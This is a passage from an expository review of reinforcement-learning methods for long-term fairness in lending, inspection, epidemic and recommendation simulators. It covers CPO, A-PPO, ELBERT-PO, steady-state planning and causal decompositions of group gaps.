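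In a single round, a fairness limit can reduce the number of incidents discovered but never increase it. In the long-run simulation, however, D'Amour and colleagues found that a greedy agent with no fairness rule was both the fairest agent they tested and the one that discovered the most incidents, as Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) report in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. A likely reason is that neglected sites get worse until the greedy agent turns to them.

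In the college simulator, students can change the features that the college sees, at different costs. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives preparation courses as an example. Suppose a college wants to admit everyone with a true score of at least 60, and coaching can add up to 20 points for applicants in group A but only 10 for applicants in group B. A cut-off of 60 would have correctly sorted last year's applicants, who had no coaching. Once applicants use coaching to reach the cut-off, the college admits people in A with true scores as low as 40 and people in B with true scores as low as 50. If it raises the cut-off to 80, it admits the right people from A but rejects qualified applicants from B with true scores between 60 and 70. Qualified applicants in A with true scores below 80 now have to pay for coaching to get in.

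### Equal rates in every round, unequal rates overall

The lending simulation also revealed a problem with the fairness measure. The second bank equalised approval rates among good borrowers at every step, yet the rates over the whole simulation were unequal. A two-round example shows how this can happen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Round 2 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
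| Both rounds | 19 of 110 (17%) | 91 of 110 (83%) |

Most of group A applied when the bank was making few loans, and most of group B applied when it was making many. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The learners L-UCBFair and R-TD3 add up the disparity in each round, so by their measure this bank is perfectly fair.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, propose comparing totals instead. Let $\eta_g^S$ be the expected total supply to group $g$ under a policy $\pi$, such as loans to people who would repay, and let $\eta_g^D$ be the group's total demand, such as all its applicants who would repay. The group's Long-term Benefit Rate is the first divided by the second, and the bias of the policy is the largest gap between groups:

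$$b(\pi) = \max_g \frac{\eta_g^S(\pi)}{\eta_g^D(\pi)} - \min_g \frac{\eta_g^S(\pi)}{\eta_g^D(\pi)}.$$

In the example, the bias is 91/110 − 19/110, or about 65 percentage points. With only one round, the measure is the same as the static one.

Xu and colleagues mainly object that round-by-round measures treat members of the same group differently depending on when they apply. One extra loan to group A raises its approval rate by 1 point in round 1 but by 10 points in round 2. A learner trained to reduce measured disparity may therefore favour applicants in one round over equally deserving applicants in another. Under the total measure, either loan raises A's rate by 1/110, or about 0.9 points.

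Someone who prefers the round-by-round measure could answer that every applicant in the example had the same chance as everyone else in that round. The bank may also be unable to close the overall gap by reallocating loans. It made 11 loans in round 1 and 99 in round 2. Even if it had given all 11 first-round loans to A and approved all ten of A's applicants in the second round, A would have received only 21 loans for 110 applications, or 19 per cent. The bank could equalise the totals only by changing how much it lends in each round, perhaps by refusing people in B it would otherwise approve.

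The choice between the two measures depends on why A's applications fell from 100 to 10. If the refusals in round 1 discouraged people in A from applying again, the total measure seems right, because the bank helped cause the drop and the matching rates in round 2 hide the damage. If the drop had nothing to do with the bank, for instance because a factory that employed much of A closed in a year when credit was tight, the round-by-round measure seems better. Neither measure distinguishes the two cases, because the counts can be the same in both.

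The formal definition also weights rounds less evenly than the example suggests. Xu and colleagues discount supply and demand by $\gamma^t$, so a later loan counts for less than an earlier one. Two approvals in different rounds count equally only if $\gamma$ is 1, the value the researchers use to compute the bias they report.

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) imposes a traditional fairness rule on decisions and a separate long-term requirement on the states that the population reaches, rejecting the use of one measure for both. A bank could fail the long-term requirement by leaving a group poorer, even if it had approved both groups at equal rates by either way of counting.

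### Keeping each update within a limit

The algorithms described so far penalize unfairness and adjust the size of the penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) instead builds a limit into each policy update. The method, known as CPO, was designed for constrained problems in general and has become a common baseline in fairness research.

CPO relies on the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much more total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ than if it follows its present policy there. A second function, $A_C(s,a)$, does the same for cost, which here means unfairness. From its present policy $\pi_k$, the agent looks for the new policy $\pi$ that solves

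$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The states in these averages come from runs of the old policy and the actions from the new one. $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected total cost of the old policy, so the first constraint keeps the predicted cost of the new policy at or below the limit $d$. The second constraint limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This limit is needed because the agent has data only about states that the old policy visits, and its predictions become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

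Suppose the policy has an expected cost of 4 and the limit is 5. The agent can pursue more reward as long as the predicted cost rises by no more than 1. If estimation errors have pushed the cost up to 5.5, the agent must first reduce it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that CPO needs extra steps to recover from such violations, and that recovery is often difficult. The paper introduces a simpler alternative called FOCOPS.

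CPO does have a worst-case guarantee. The true cost of the new policy can exceed the limit by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in cost, in any single state, from switching to the new policy's actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If the cost in each step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. A long horizon is exactly what long-term fairness calls for, and it is where this guarantee is weakest.

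*Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapts CPO to a system that recommends items such as films. The groups are popular and unpopular items, and the goal is to give both a fair share of exposure. Unlike a person's race or sex, an item's group can change because of the system's decisions, since a film that the system keeps recommending may become popular.

The constraint is on the number of popular items in each list. If popular items may get at most four times as much exposure as the rest, a list of ten can contain up to eight of them. The limit applies to the discounted total, so one list can contain nine if later lists contain few enough to compensate. Updating the popularity labels over time prevents a system from getting credit for helping an unpopular item when it promotes a formerly obscure film that became a hit months ago.

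Ge and colleagues report that their method did better than the alternatives on recommendation quality, short-term fairness and long-term fairness across several real datasets. This supports the case for treating group membership as changeable. But historical ratings don't record how people would have responded to recommendations they never received, so the evidence for the long-run effect is weaker than for recommendation quality. The result also concerns items, whose exposure a platform can change at once, whereas a person's ability to repay a loan responds much more slowly, if at all.

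### Penalising actions that widen the gap

Yu, Qin and colleagues start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits each change of policy by clipping it and needs less computation than CPO. They leave the reward alone and change the advantage. If $\Delta_t$ is the disparity before an action and $\Delta_{t+1}$ the disparity after it, the new advantage is

$$\hat A_\beta = \beta_0 \hat A - \beta_1\,[\Delta_t-\omega]_+ - \beta_2\,[\Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t]_+,$$

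where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, $\hat A$ is the ordinary estimate of the advantage, and the three $\beta$s are weights. The last term applies only while $\Delta_t$ is above $\omega$, the disparity that the designer will tolerate. Suppose $\omega$ is 0.05 and the disparity is 0.20. An action that raises it to 0.23 incurs penalties of 0.15 and 0.03 before weighting. One that lowers it to 0.17 incurs only the first. That first penalty is the same whatever the agent does next, and in an ordinary policy gradient such a term cancels out on average, so most of the steering probably comes from the second.

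Xu and colleagues criticise the method of Yu, Qin and colleagues for looking only one step ahead, since an action can leave the disparity unchanged now and widen it ten steps later. The two teams agree about what to measure, however. Yu, Qin and colleagues already compute $\Delta_t$ for inspections from total discoveries and incidents up to step $t$.

The experiments compared advantage regularisation (A-PPO) with CPO, simple human-designed rules, and two other versions of PPO. G-PPO ignores fairness, and R-PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward. In the standard inspection problem, with six inspectors and five sites, all three versions of PPO earned more reward than the greedy rule. A-PPO and R-PPO did about equally well, and CPO did poorly.

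With ten sites instead of five, A-PPO clearly beat R-PPO, CPO matched A-PPO on fairness, and the greedy rule collapsed. D'Amour and colleagues had found the greedy rule to be both the most effective and the fairest, but it fails with this one changed parameter because it tends to concentrate on one site at a time. If it sends all six inspectors to one site, that site's incident rate falls by 0.6 while each of the others rises by 0.1. The total therefore falls by 0.2 per step with five sites but rises by 0.3 with ten. Spreading the inspectors over six of the ten sites would still lower the total by 0.2.

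In the lending experiment, every agent with a fairness constraint except CPO made more profit than G-PPO, which pursued profit alone. Yu, Qin and colleagues point out that the more profitable agents made more loans. But a fairness constraint cannot raise the highest possible profit, so G-PPO had not found the most profitable policy. The comparison therefore shows that fairness terms helped this learner during training, perhaps by pushing it to lend more, but not that fair lending is more profitable. The fairest agent was a bank that followed an equal-opportunity rule and knew every score distribution and repayment probability in advance. A-PPO was nearly as fair without that information and made more money.

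A third environment simulates an epidemic in a small social network with two communities. The agent can vaccinate one person per step, and the disparity is the difference between the communities in vaccinations per new infection. A-PPO and R-PPO were equally fair, but R-PPO had slightly better health outcomes. CPO had the worst health outcomes but was among the fairest agents. It was also among the fairest in the lending environment, where it failed to make a profit.

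On either measure, an agent can easily achieve a low disparity while performing its task badly, so a low disparity means little on its own. A bank that refuses everyone approves 0 per cent of the good borrowers in each group, and an agency that vaccinates nobody gives both communities a ratio of zero.

### Training on total supply and demand

Xu and colleagues train a policy directly on the Long-term Benefit Rate. Their algorithm, ELBERT-PO, maximises total reward minus a weight $\alpha$ times the squared bias:

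$$J(\pi) = \eta(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2.$$

CPO cannot handle this bias directly, because it requires a cost that adds up over steps, and a ratio of two totals does not. Xu and colleagues get round the difficulty with the quotient rule from calculus. A small change in a group's supply $S$ and demand $D$ changes its rate by about

$$\frac{\Delta S}{D} - \frac{S\,\Delta D}{D^2}.$$

Both totals add up over steps, so a standard learner can estimate how an action affects each. In the earlier example, where A received 19 loans for 110 applications, one more loan raises A's rate by 0.91 points, and one more application lowers it by 0.16 points. ELBERT-PO combines these effects into a single fairness-aware advantage and passes it to PPO. This takes extra computation because the method needs one network to predict reward and two for each group, which makes five networks for two groups and eleven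 for five groups.

The researchers compared ELBERT-PO with the three versions of PPO in the same kinds of environment.

| Environment | ELBERT-PO's bias | Comparison with the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.02 | 87.5% lower than G-PPO; over 75% lower than R-PPO and A-PPO |
| Epidemic, harder version | 0.01 | R-PPO reached the same bias with much less reward; A-PPO's bias was relatively large |
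| Inspections, harder version | Lowest of the four | Highest reward of the four |

These differences are large, and ELBERT-PO also achieved high reward. But the bias in lending fell both because the disadvantaged group received more loans and because it had fewer qualified applicants, which shrinks the denominator of its approval rate. Suppose a bank approves 50 of a group's 100 qualified applicants. If 20 of those it refused later stop being qualified, the group's approval rate rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent with no extra loans.

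Xu and colleagues found only a mild fall in qualified applicants, but acknowledge that the measure ignores the size of demand. They suggest adding a term that rewards the policy for keeping the group's demand high. In an epidemic, demand means new infections, so the designer would want to reward keeping it low. To use the objective, someone has to decide in each case whether a group is better off with more demand or less.

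### How far the simulators can rank methods

Xu and colleagues obtained two of their three main results after changing the environments. In the original epidemic environment, ELBERT-PO, A-PPO and R-PPO all reached almost the same low bias. In the original inspection environment, even G-PPO had a bias of only about 0.05, and the researchers call that environment "too easy". They changed the epidemic so that recovered patients became susceptible again with a 20 per cent probability per step. For inspections, they raised the number of inspectors from 6 to 30 and the initial number of incidents from 22.5 to 107.5 per step, gave each site its own dynamics, and penalised only missed incidents instead of rewarding discoveries.

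Making a test harder is reasonable if every method passes it, but here the team that proposed the method also chose the new difficulties, which include making the worst sites slow to improve. Yu, Qin and colleagues likewise found their method's clearest advantage after doubling the number of sites. Neither team shows that its harder test is closer to any real inspection service than the easier one.

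Tuning is another problem. For the harder inspection environment, Xu and colleagues raised ELBERT-PO's fairness weight from 50 to 20,000 and R-PPO's from 10 to 20. They list one set of A-PPO weights for both versions, although the scale of the problem had changed, so A-PPO might have done better with weights chosen for the new environment. ELBERT-PO's results also depend on its fairness weight. Raising the weight increased the reward in lending, reduced the reward in the epidemics and made no difference to the reward in the original inspection problem. A very large weight could increase the bias again.

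*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, a newer paper by another team, ranks these methods differently. It tests them in three environments that start from real data, with fairness settings tuned for each method. The table shows the average disparity, measured by equal opportunity in lending, accuracy in criminal justice and qualification rates in school admissions.

| Method | Lending | Criminal justice | School admissions |
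|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| A-PPO | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

ELBERT-PO beats A-PPO only in lending, and in the other two environments it does worse than a learner that ignores fairness. This is not a clean replication, because the methods received outcomes only for people they had accepted, a setting neither A-PPO nor ELBERT-PO was designed for. In lending, that restriction made the measured disparity zero whatever the agent did. The table therefore gives little evidence about which objective is best when all outcomes are visible, but it does show that ELBERT-PO loses its lead under a realistic change in what the agent can observe.

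The same experiment also tested A-PPO with access to everyone's true outcomes. The disparity in lending fell to 0.05, but the bank made only about a quarter of the profit it made with the reward-only learner. A-PPO had earned more than the reward-only learner in Yu, Qin and colleagues' lending simulator, so its effect on profit was reversed between these two simplified models of a bank.

In the criminal-justice environment, where the agent decides whom to release on bail, ranking methods by reward mostly favors those that deny it. Every agent started with 1,000 points and none finished with more. FOCOPS finished with exactly 1,000 in every run, the score an agent gets by never granting bail, while ELBERT-PO finished with 758.

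Other recent work varies the environment more systematically. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses the lending simulator of D'Amour and colleagues in three settings instead of one, and adds a drift in people's qualifications that is unrelated to the bank's decisions. *FairSense* is designed to estimate how strongly each parameter, such as the bank's utility or the choice of agent, affects long-term fairness. Such estimates are more useful to a bank than a ranking from one setting because they indicate which facts the bank needs to find out about its customers.

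For recommendation, *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025) tunes every baseline by grid search and averages over five random seeds, which partly addresses the complaint about tuning. Its simulator, KuaiSim, draws on data from real users and predicts their feedback with a trained model. But the simulator also ends a session early if the recommendations are too unfair. A fairer method can therefore collect more reward just because its sessions last longer, which is not evidence that real users leave unfair platforms.

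Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, observe the same problem across reinforcement learning, where comparisons of methods are "critically sensitive to environmental design", reward structures and chance. They construct test systems whose best policy is known in advance, so that researchers can measure how far each method falls short of it. Such a test would have shown that G-PPO was missing profit in the lending experiment, though it could not show whether the system resembles a real population.

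More environments would make more tests possible, and Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) have proposed some in which several decision-makers act on the same population. They describe the lack of realistic environments as a significant challenge, given how little real-world data there is to build them from. The same shortage of data makes the simulations in *FairSense* hard to check. *FairSense* compares them with earlier analyses of long-term fairness, but those are also models, so agreement may only mean that they share assumptions.

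ML-fairness-gym's developers did not intend it to rank methods, and they decided against leaderboards because different notions of fairness are hard to compare. On the project's page *Environments*, they call the simulators "stylized toy examples" and warn that good performance in one does not certify a system for real use. They were trying to keep researchers from confusing solving a simulator with using one, a distinction also made in the title of *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026).

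The simulators are much better at refuting general claims. One counterexample, even in an unrealistic simulator, is enough to show that equal opportunity at every step can leave the totals unequal, or that a greedy rule can work with five sites and fail with ten. Showing that ELBERT-PO or A-PPO is the better choice for a particular bank, however, requires a realistic simulator. The bank would need evidence of how its own applicants respond to loans and refusals, and would have to rerun the comparison with those responses instead of the hand-set ones.

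## Planning for an equal steady state when the environment itself is unequal

Suppose a bank has measured how loans affect its applicants and found that the same loan helps one group more than another. Members of group A might use their loans for the same training as members of group B but earn less from it, because employers promote them less often. If the bank treats both groups alike, their outcomes will be unequal even if they started out equal.

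A model with two states shows how large the effect can be. Everyone is in either low or high standing, and the bank lends to everyone. In each round, 20 per cent of B's low-standing members rise, but only 10 per cent of A's do. In both groups, 10 per cent of high-standing members fall back. If $u$ is the rate of rising and $f$ the rate of falling, a group's share in high standing stops changing once equal numbers rise and fall, which happens at

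$$h^* = \frac{u}{u+f}.$$

B settles at 0.2/0.3, or 67 per cent, and A at 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent. If both groups start at 50 per cent, A stays there while B climbs to 55 per cent after one round and 58.5 after two.

### Two ways to close the gap

The bank can close the gap by holding B back. If it lends to only half of B's low-standing members, and those it refuses stay where they are, B's rate of rising drops to 10 per cent and B also settles at 50 per cent, but nobody in A is better off.

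The other way is to give A more support. A would reach 67 per cent if mentoring doubled its members' rate of rising, or if better job security halved their rate of falling back. The bank cannot raise A's share by lending more, because it already lends to everyone in A. Extra loans would help only if the bank had been refusing some of A's members. If it instead lent to half of the low-standing members of each group, B would settle at 50 per cent and A at 33, and the bank could then bring A up to 50 by lending to all of A.

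The effect of a one-off grant fades. If the government moves enough people into high standing to bring A to 67 per cent at once, A's share drops to 63 per cent in the next round and is within two points of 50 again after ten rounds. The rates determine the share at which a group settles, whatever share it starts from.

### Choosing one policy for the long run

Rateike, Valera and Forré build a planning method on this fact in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*. The bank estimates the dynamics from past records instead of learning them by trial, then computes a single policy that it never has to change. They argue that this suits lending because the effects of a loan can take years to appear. A bank that keeps updating its policy also treats identical applicants differently depending on when they apply.

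Let $\pi(d \mid x,s)$ be the probability that the bank makes decision $d$ for a member of group $s$ with score $x$, and let $\ell(y \mid x,s)$ be the probability of outcome $y$, such as repayment. The dynamics $g$ give the probability of each next score. An applicant then moves from score $x$ to score $k$ with probability

$$P^s_\pi(x,k) = \sum_{y} \ell(y \mid x,s) \sum_{d} \pi(d \mid x,s)\, g(k \mid x,d,y,s).$$

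A distribution of scores $\mu^s$ is stationary if another round leaves it unchanged, $\mu^s = \mu^s P^s_\pi$. The planner looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi\ J(\mu_\pi,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\mu_\pi,\pi) \ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ P^s_\pi \text{ converging for every group } s.$$

In the main example, $J$ is the negative of the bank's steady-state profit, and $C$ requires the steady-state equal-opportunity gap to be at most 0.01.

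The last constraint comes from a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. A chain approaches the same steady state from every starting point if it is irreducible, meaning people can eventually get from any score to any other, and aperiodic, meaning they do not return to a score only at fixed intervals, such as every second round. Rateike and colleagues meet both conditions by giving every move a positive probability. Even a refused applicant has about a 3 per cent chance per round of moving to each of the other score classes. The method therefore assumes that no damage is permanent, as do the algorithms for a single continuing run.

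If no policy solves the problem, no other method can reach the target and stay there under the same assumptions, because its policy would have to satisfy the same steady-state equation. In the two-state example, no lending policy can keep A at 67 per cent. Failing to find a solution is weaker evidence that the target is unreachable, because the solver could miss one. Rateike and colleagues describe the problem as linear when there are only a few score classes, but the steady state depends on the policy through ratios like $u/(u+f)$, so the problem is not linear in general.

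### What the fixed policy gives up

The main test uses American credit scores sorted into four classes, so a policy consists of eight approval probabilities, four for each group. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Computing the eight probabilities took less than ten seconds on a laptop. Rateike and colleagues compared the resulting policy, which stays fixed, over 200 rounds with models that the bank retrains every round, some with a penalty for the equal-opportunity gap.

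The retrained model with the stronger penalty closed the gap by lending to everyone. With half that penalty, the model approved about 85 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 90 per cent of the other. Both versions lost money. The fixed policy was as fair as the stronger-penalty model and earned slightly less than the retrained model that ignored fairness. But for about the first 20 rounds, its approval rates for the two groups differed widely.

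Fairness probably costs the bank more than this comparison implies. According to an earlier version of the paper, the retrained models approve anyone with an estimated chance of repaying above 50 per cent, although the bank needs 80 per cent to break even. A bank that maximised profit would refuse many of these applicants and earn more.

The assumed dynamics also do not include the hardest case. A Black borrower who repays has a 60 per cent chance of moving up a class, compared with 40 per cent for a white borrower who repays. This is the reverse of the two-state example, although differences in repayment rates may offset some of this advantage.

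The choice of target can matter as much as the method. Rateike and colleagues also planned for a non-profit lender that wants to make as many people as possible able to repay without itself losing money in the long run. When they assumed that refused applicants work to improve their scores, the best policy refused every member of the advantaged group. When refusals had almost no effect on scores, about 80 per cent of people could eventually repay a loan, but only about 40 per cent got one. A lender can thus meet its target for how many people are able to repay by denying people the loans that would make that ability useful to them.

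Changing the dynamics can improve the steady state. In one simulation, advising refused applicants on how to qualify raised the share of good borrowers who got loans from about 81 to 94 per cent. However, the advice was remarkably effective. Refused members of the disadvantaged group had a 73 to 83 per cent chance of moving up a class each round, compared with 43 per cent for the other group.

### Finding where a gap comes from

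Before choosing a remedy, a bank needs to know whether the environment is creating the gap. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, propose a test. They call the dynamics fair if group membership has no direct effect on the reward or the next state, so that two people in the same state who receive the same decision have the same prospects. The direct effect on the next state $S'$ is

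$$\text{NDE} = \sum_{s,a}\Big(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid B,s,a] - \mathbb{E}[S' \mid A,s,a]\Big)\Pr(s,a \mid A),$$

where $s$ is now the state and $a$ the decision. The formula takes A's members as they are and calculates how much better they would do next round if they responded to decisions as B's members do. In the two-state example, half of A is in low standing and would rise at a rate of 20 per cent instead of 10. The direct effect is therefore 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points, and the dynamics are unfair.

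The remaining 11.7 points of the 16.7-point gap arise because more of B is already in high standing. Deng and colleagues count this as an indirect effect, a category that includes inequality inherited from the past. In this example, though, the same unequal rates produced all of the inherited inequality. The test correctly detects that the environment is unfair, but it understates how much of the gap the environment has produced because it measures only a single round.

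The direct effect can be zero even when the dynamics are unfair, because a loan might help A more in one state and B more in another, and these differences could cancel out. The estimate also depends on what the state includes. If A's members have less family wealth and the bank does not record wealth, the formula counts the effect of wealth as an effect of group membership.

Deng and colleagues tested the formula in a version of the inspection simulator from ML-fairness-gym. The estimated effects were close to zero when both groups faced the same rules and grew as one group was given a larger advantage. They also built a learner, InsightFair, which treats the groups differently if it detects unfair dynamics. If it doesn't, it makes the same decisions for both groups once their states are nearly equal. In an unfair environment, InsightFair greatly reduced the gap in long-run reward but earned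 slightly less in total than a learner that ignored fairness. A learner designed to equalize the groups' states also reduced the gap, but by making the advantaged group worse off.

These experiments measure a group's well-being by the learner's own reward. That is reasonable for an inspection service, whose reward depends on catching problems. For a bank whose reward is profit, the same method would equalise the bank's profit from each group, which is not what borrowers care about.

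### Splitting the gap in what people gain

Lear and Zhang, in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure gains in qualification instead. Their long-term goal, qualification gain parity, requires members of both groups to gain equally on average over the whole process. To explain a gap in gains, they compare the bank's policy with two imaginary ones. One refuses everyone. Under the other, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but each round's gain is counted as if the bank had refused them.

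Take the two-state example again, with everyone starting in low standing and receiving loans for two rounds. Each rise counts as +1 and each fall as −1. At the end, 34 per cent of B and 18 per cent of A are in high standing, a gap of 16 points. It has three parts:

- The direct effect of the loans is 17 points. Loans lift 36 per cent of B and 19 per cent of A.
- The indirect effect is −1 point. After the first round, B has more people in high standing who can fall back.
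- The spurious effect is zero, because neither group would have changed without loans. It would be positive if B's members also improved faster without any help from the bank.

This measure ignores initial differences between the groups. If A starts at 30 per cent and B at 60, and both gain 10 points, the gains are equal but the gap is still 30 points. Lear and Zhang correct for this by adding an imaginary earlier round in which the groups were alike, so the initial gap counts as part of B's gain.

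In their lending simulations, a learner with a penalty for unequal gains produced smaller gaps than earlier methods did, at a fairly competitive profit. The smaller gaps are expected, since the earlier methods had different goals. The direct effect also changed much more during training than the indirect one, which suggests that a bank can correct the immediate effects of its decisions more easily than the delayed ones.

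### When short-term and long-term fairness agree

Lear and Zhang connect their long-term goal to a single-round rule called benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, regardless of group. If the two groups have the same distribution of benefits in the states they pass through, the rule also removes the direct part of the long-term gap. In the simulations, putting more weight on benefit fairness reduced the direct effect.

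The two-state example violates that condition because a loan increases a low-standing person's chance of rising by 20 percentage points in B but only 10 in A. Under benefit fairness, the bank may then lend to low-standing members of B and refuse all those in A. Lear and Zhang suggest adjusting how gains are counted so that the benefit no longer depends on the group, while also asking why the benefits differ. If each rise or fall in A counted double, A's total gain after two rounds would be 36 and B's would be 34. These totals are nearly equal, even though almost twice as many members of B as of A would be in high standing.

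The goals are easier to reconcile if the environment treats both groups alike. Deng and colleagues show that once any inherited gap has closed, equal decisions then produce equal states and equal results. Conflicts between single-round rules can also disappear. For example, a bank with perfect foresight meets demographic parity once both groups repay at the same rate. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) develops this idea, resolving conflicts between definitions of group fairness through a policymaker's ability to steer the population.

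Temporary help can protect people before the population reaches that point. Rateike and colleagues simulated a one-off change in credit scores in round three, like one a subsidy might cause. One population met the fairness limit from round seven onwards and still reached the same steady state as it did without the change. In another, the change widened the gap and the population took longer to reach that state, so a subsidy has to be carefully targeted.

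### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

The convergence theorem does not guarantee that the population ends up where the planner intended. Suppose the bank aims for 50 per cent in both groups by lending to all of A and half of B, but A's true rate of rising is 7 per cent instead of 10. The population still settles, with A at 41 per cent and B at 50.

Rateike and colleagues measured this kind of error in a simulation of bail decisions based on 5,278 American criminal-justice records. They generated a history of past decisions, estimated the dynamics from it, and ran the resulting policies under the true dynamics for 200 rounds. They again tolerated a gap of 0.01.

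| How the planner learned the dynamics | Utility per round at the end | Gap at the end | Sum of the gaps over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew them exactly | 0.0489 | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| Estimated them from past records | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Learned live, starting from a guess | 0.0425 | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| Estimated them, then updated live for ten rounds | 0.0486 | 0.010 | 5.1 |

The policy based on past records alone was almost as useful as the ideal one, but its gap was seven times the tolerated size. An organisation that monitored only its own utility would therefore not notice the error. Ten rounds of updating nearly removed the error, although they could take decades if each round lasts several years.

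More data does not solve the problem if the data came from a biased policy. In the earlier version, Rateike and colleagues simulated 50,000 credit records under different lending rules. One rule approved 90 per cent of high-scoring applicants from the advantaged group and 30 per cent of those from the disadvantaged group. Planning from that rule's records led to a larger gap than planning from randomly approved loans, though both gaps were small. The plan based on the biased records also lent the most to the disadvantaged group, possibly including people who could not repay.

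Even the intended assumptions can be unclear. The 2024 paper states that a default leaves a borrower's score unchanged, but its printed transition tables send 90 per cent of defaulters to the lowest class. Someone who reused the method from the description alone would be planning for a different population from the one in the tables.

To find out which assumptions most need checking, *FairSense* calculated how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting explains. Across 768 versions of a lending system, the choice between a profit-maximising lender and one that follows equal opportunity explained 77 per cent, while the size of the score drop after a default explained just over 1 per cent. In the policing case, the most important factor was a feature of the environment, the chance of discovering a crime outside the predicted hot spots. It explained 69 per cent of the variation,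 so a wrong guess about it would matter far more than a wrong guess about the score drop in lending.

A ranking like this depends on the range of values the researchers try for each setting. In the lending study, a default lowered the score by 16 to 40 points and a repaid loan raised it by 8 to 20, while Liu and colleagues had assumed a drop of 150 and a rise of 75. None of the listed lending settings makes a loan more valuable to one group than to the other. The small share for score changes therefore doesn't justify ignoring unequal dynamics.

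### Who should make up the difference

Deng and colleagues conclude that if the dynamics are unfair, a decision-maker has to treat the groups differently to give them equal long-term well-being. This is mathematically correct, at least when the groups start out equal, but it doesn't imply that the bank should bear the cost. Suppose A's members rise more slowly because employers pass them over for promotion. A bank that compensates for this may lose business to one that doesn't, and the employers still have no new reason to change. The law also limits how far a lender may treat groups differently.

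On the other side, A's members are worse off whoever is at fault, and the bank may be the only institution able to act soon. Once it knows that its equal treatment widens the gap, it can't easily claim to be uninvolved. These arguments make a stronger case for asking the bank for some help than for making it remove the whole gap.

Critics of formal fairness research object to an earlier step, choosing what to include in the model. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that designers often model only the algorithm and its data, leaving out the people and institutions that determine whether the result is fair. They also warn against moving a solution from one social setting to another. That warning applies to Rateike and colleagues' suggestion that one bank could use a policy learned from another's records. The policy would transfer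 only if borrowers at both banks repay and respond in the same way.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, draw on a debate in political philosophy to argue that much fairness research starts from a picture of a just world and then tries to shrink the difference between that world and this one. Such attempts can go wrong if they ignore how the difference arose, who is responsible for it and what the intervention will do. Long-term models address the last concern, because they are built to predict the effects of interventions, but they do much less to address the other two.

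The 10 per cent in the two-state example could have several causes. Employers might be denying A's members promotions, a credit bureau might be failing to record their rent payments, or the bank itself might be charging them higher interest. Each cause makes a different party responsible and calls for a different remedy. If the interest rate is the cause, the bank is compensating for its own injustice rather than someone else's when it helps A.

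The modellers can reasonably reply that one model can compare what different institutions might do. In Rateike and colleagues' equation, the bank controls only $\pi$, but a government could change $\ell$ by regulating the cost of credit, and an organisation that advises refused applicants could change $g$. Rateike and colleagues also want affected communities to help choose the targets. *FairSense* adds that a model does not have to be accurate to reveal which uncertainties matter, and recommends building it with stakeholders and checking it against new data after deployment. A bank that uses no model still makes an assumption, usually that people do not respond to its decisions.

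This answers the claim that formal models cannot include institutions, but the lending simulations described here contain one bank and no employers, schools or rival lenders. Adding employers to the two-state model would be easy. If they began promoting A's members as often as B's, and this doubled A's rate of rising, A would reach 67 per cent without any change in the bank's policy. Testing whether employers are the cause requires evidence about promotions, which a bank's lending records do not contain.

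## Lending and hiring when the outcomes of rejected applicants are never seen

A bank sees repayment records only for the applicants it accepts, and it can reject far more than it accepts. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub. The company rejected 337,277 of them and issued 53,367 loans, of which borrowers repaid 44,723. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere between 11 and 98 per cent.

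Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are seen only for the people a decision-maker selects. In lending, a bank that underestimates how likely a group is to repay can keep making that mistake, because it refuses the loans that would have proved it wrong. If it overestimates the group instead, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate.

### How a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

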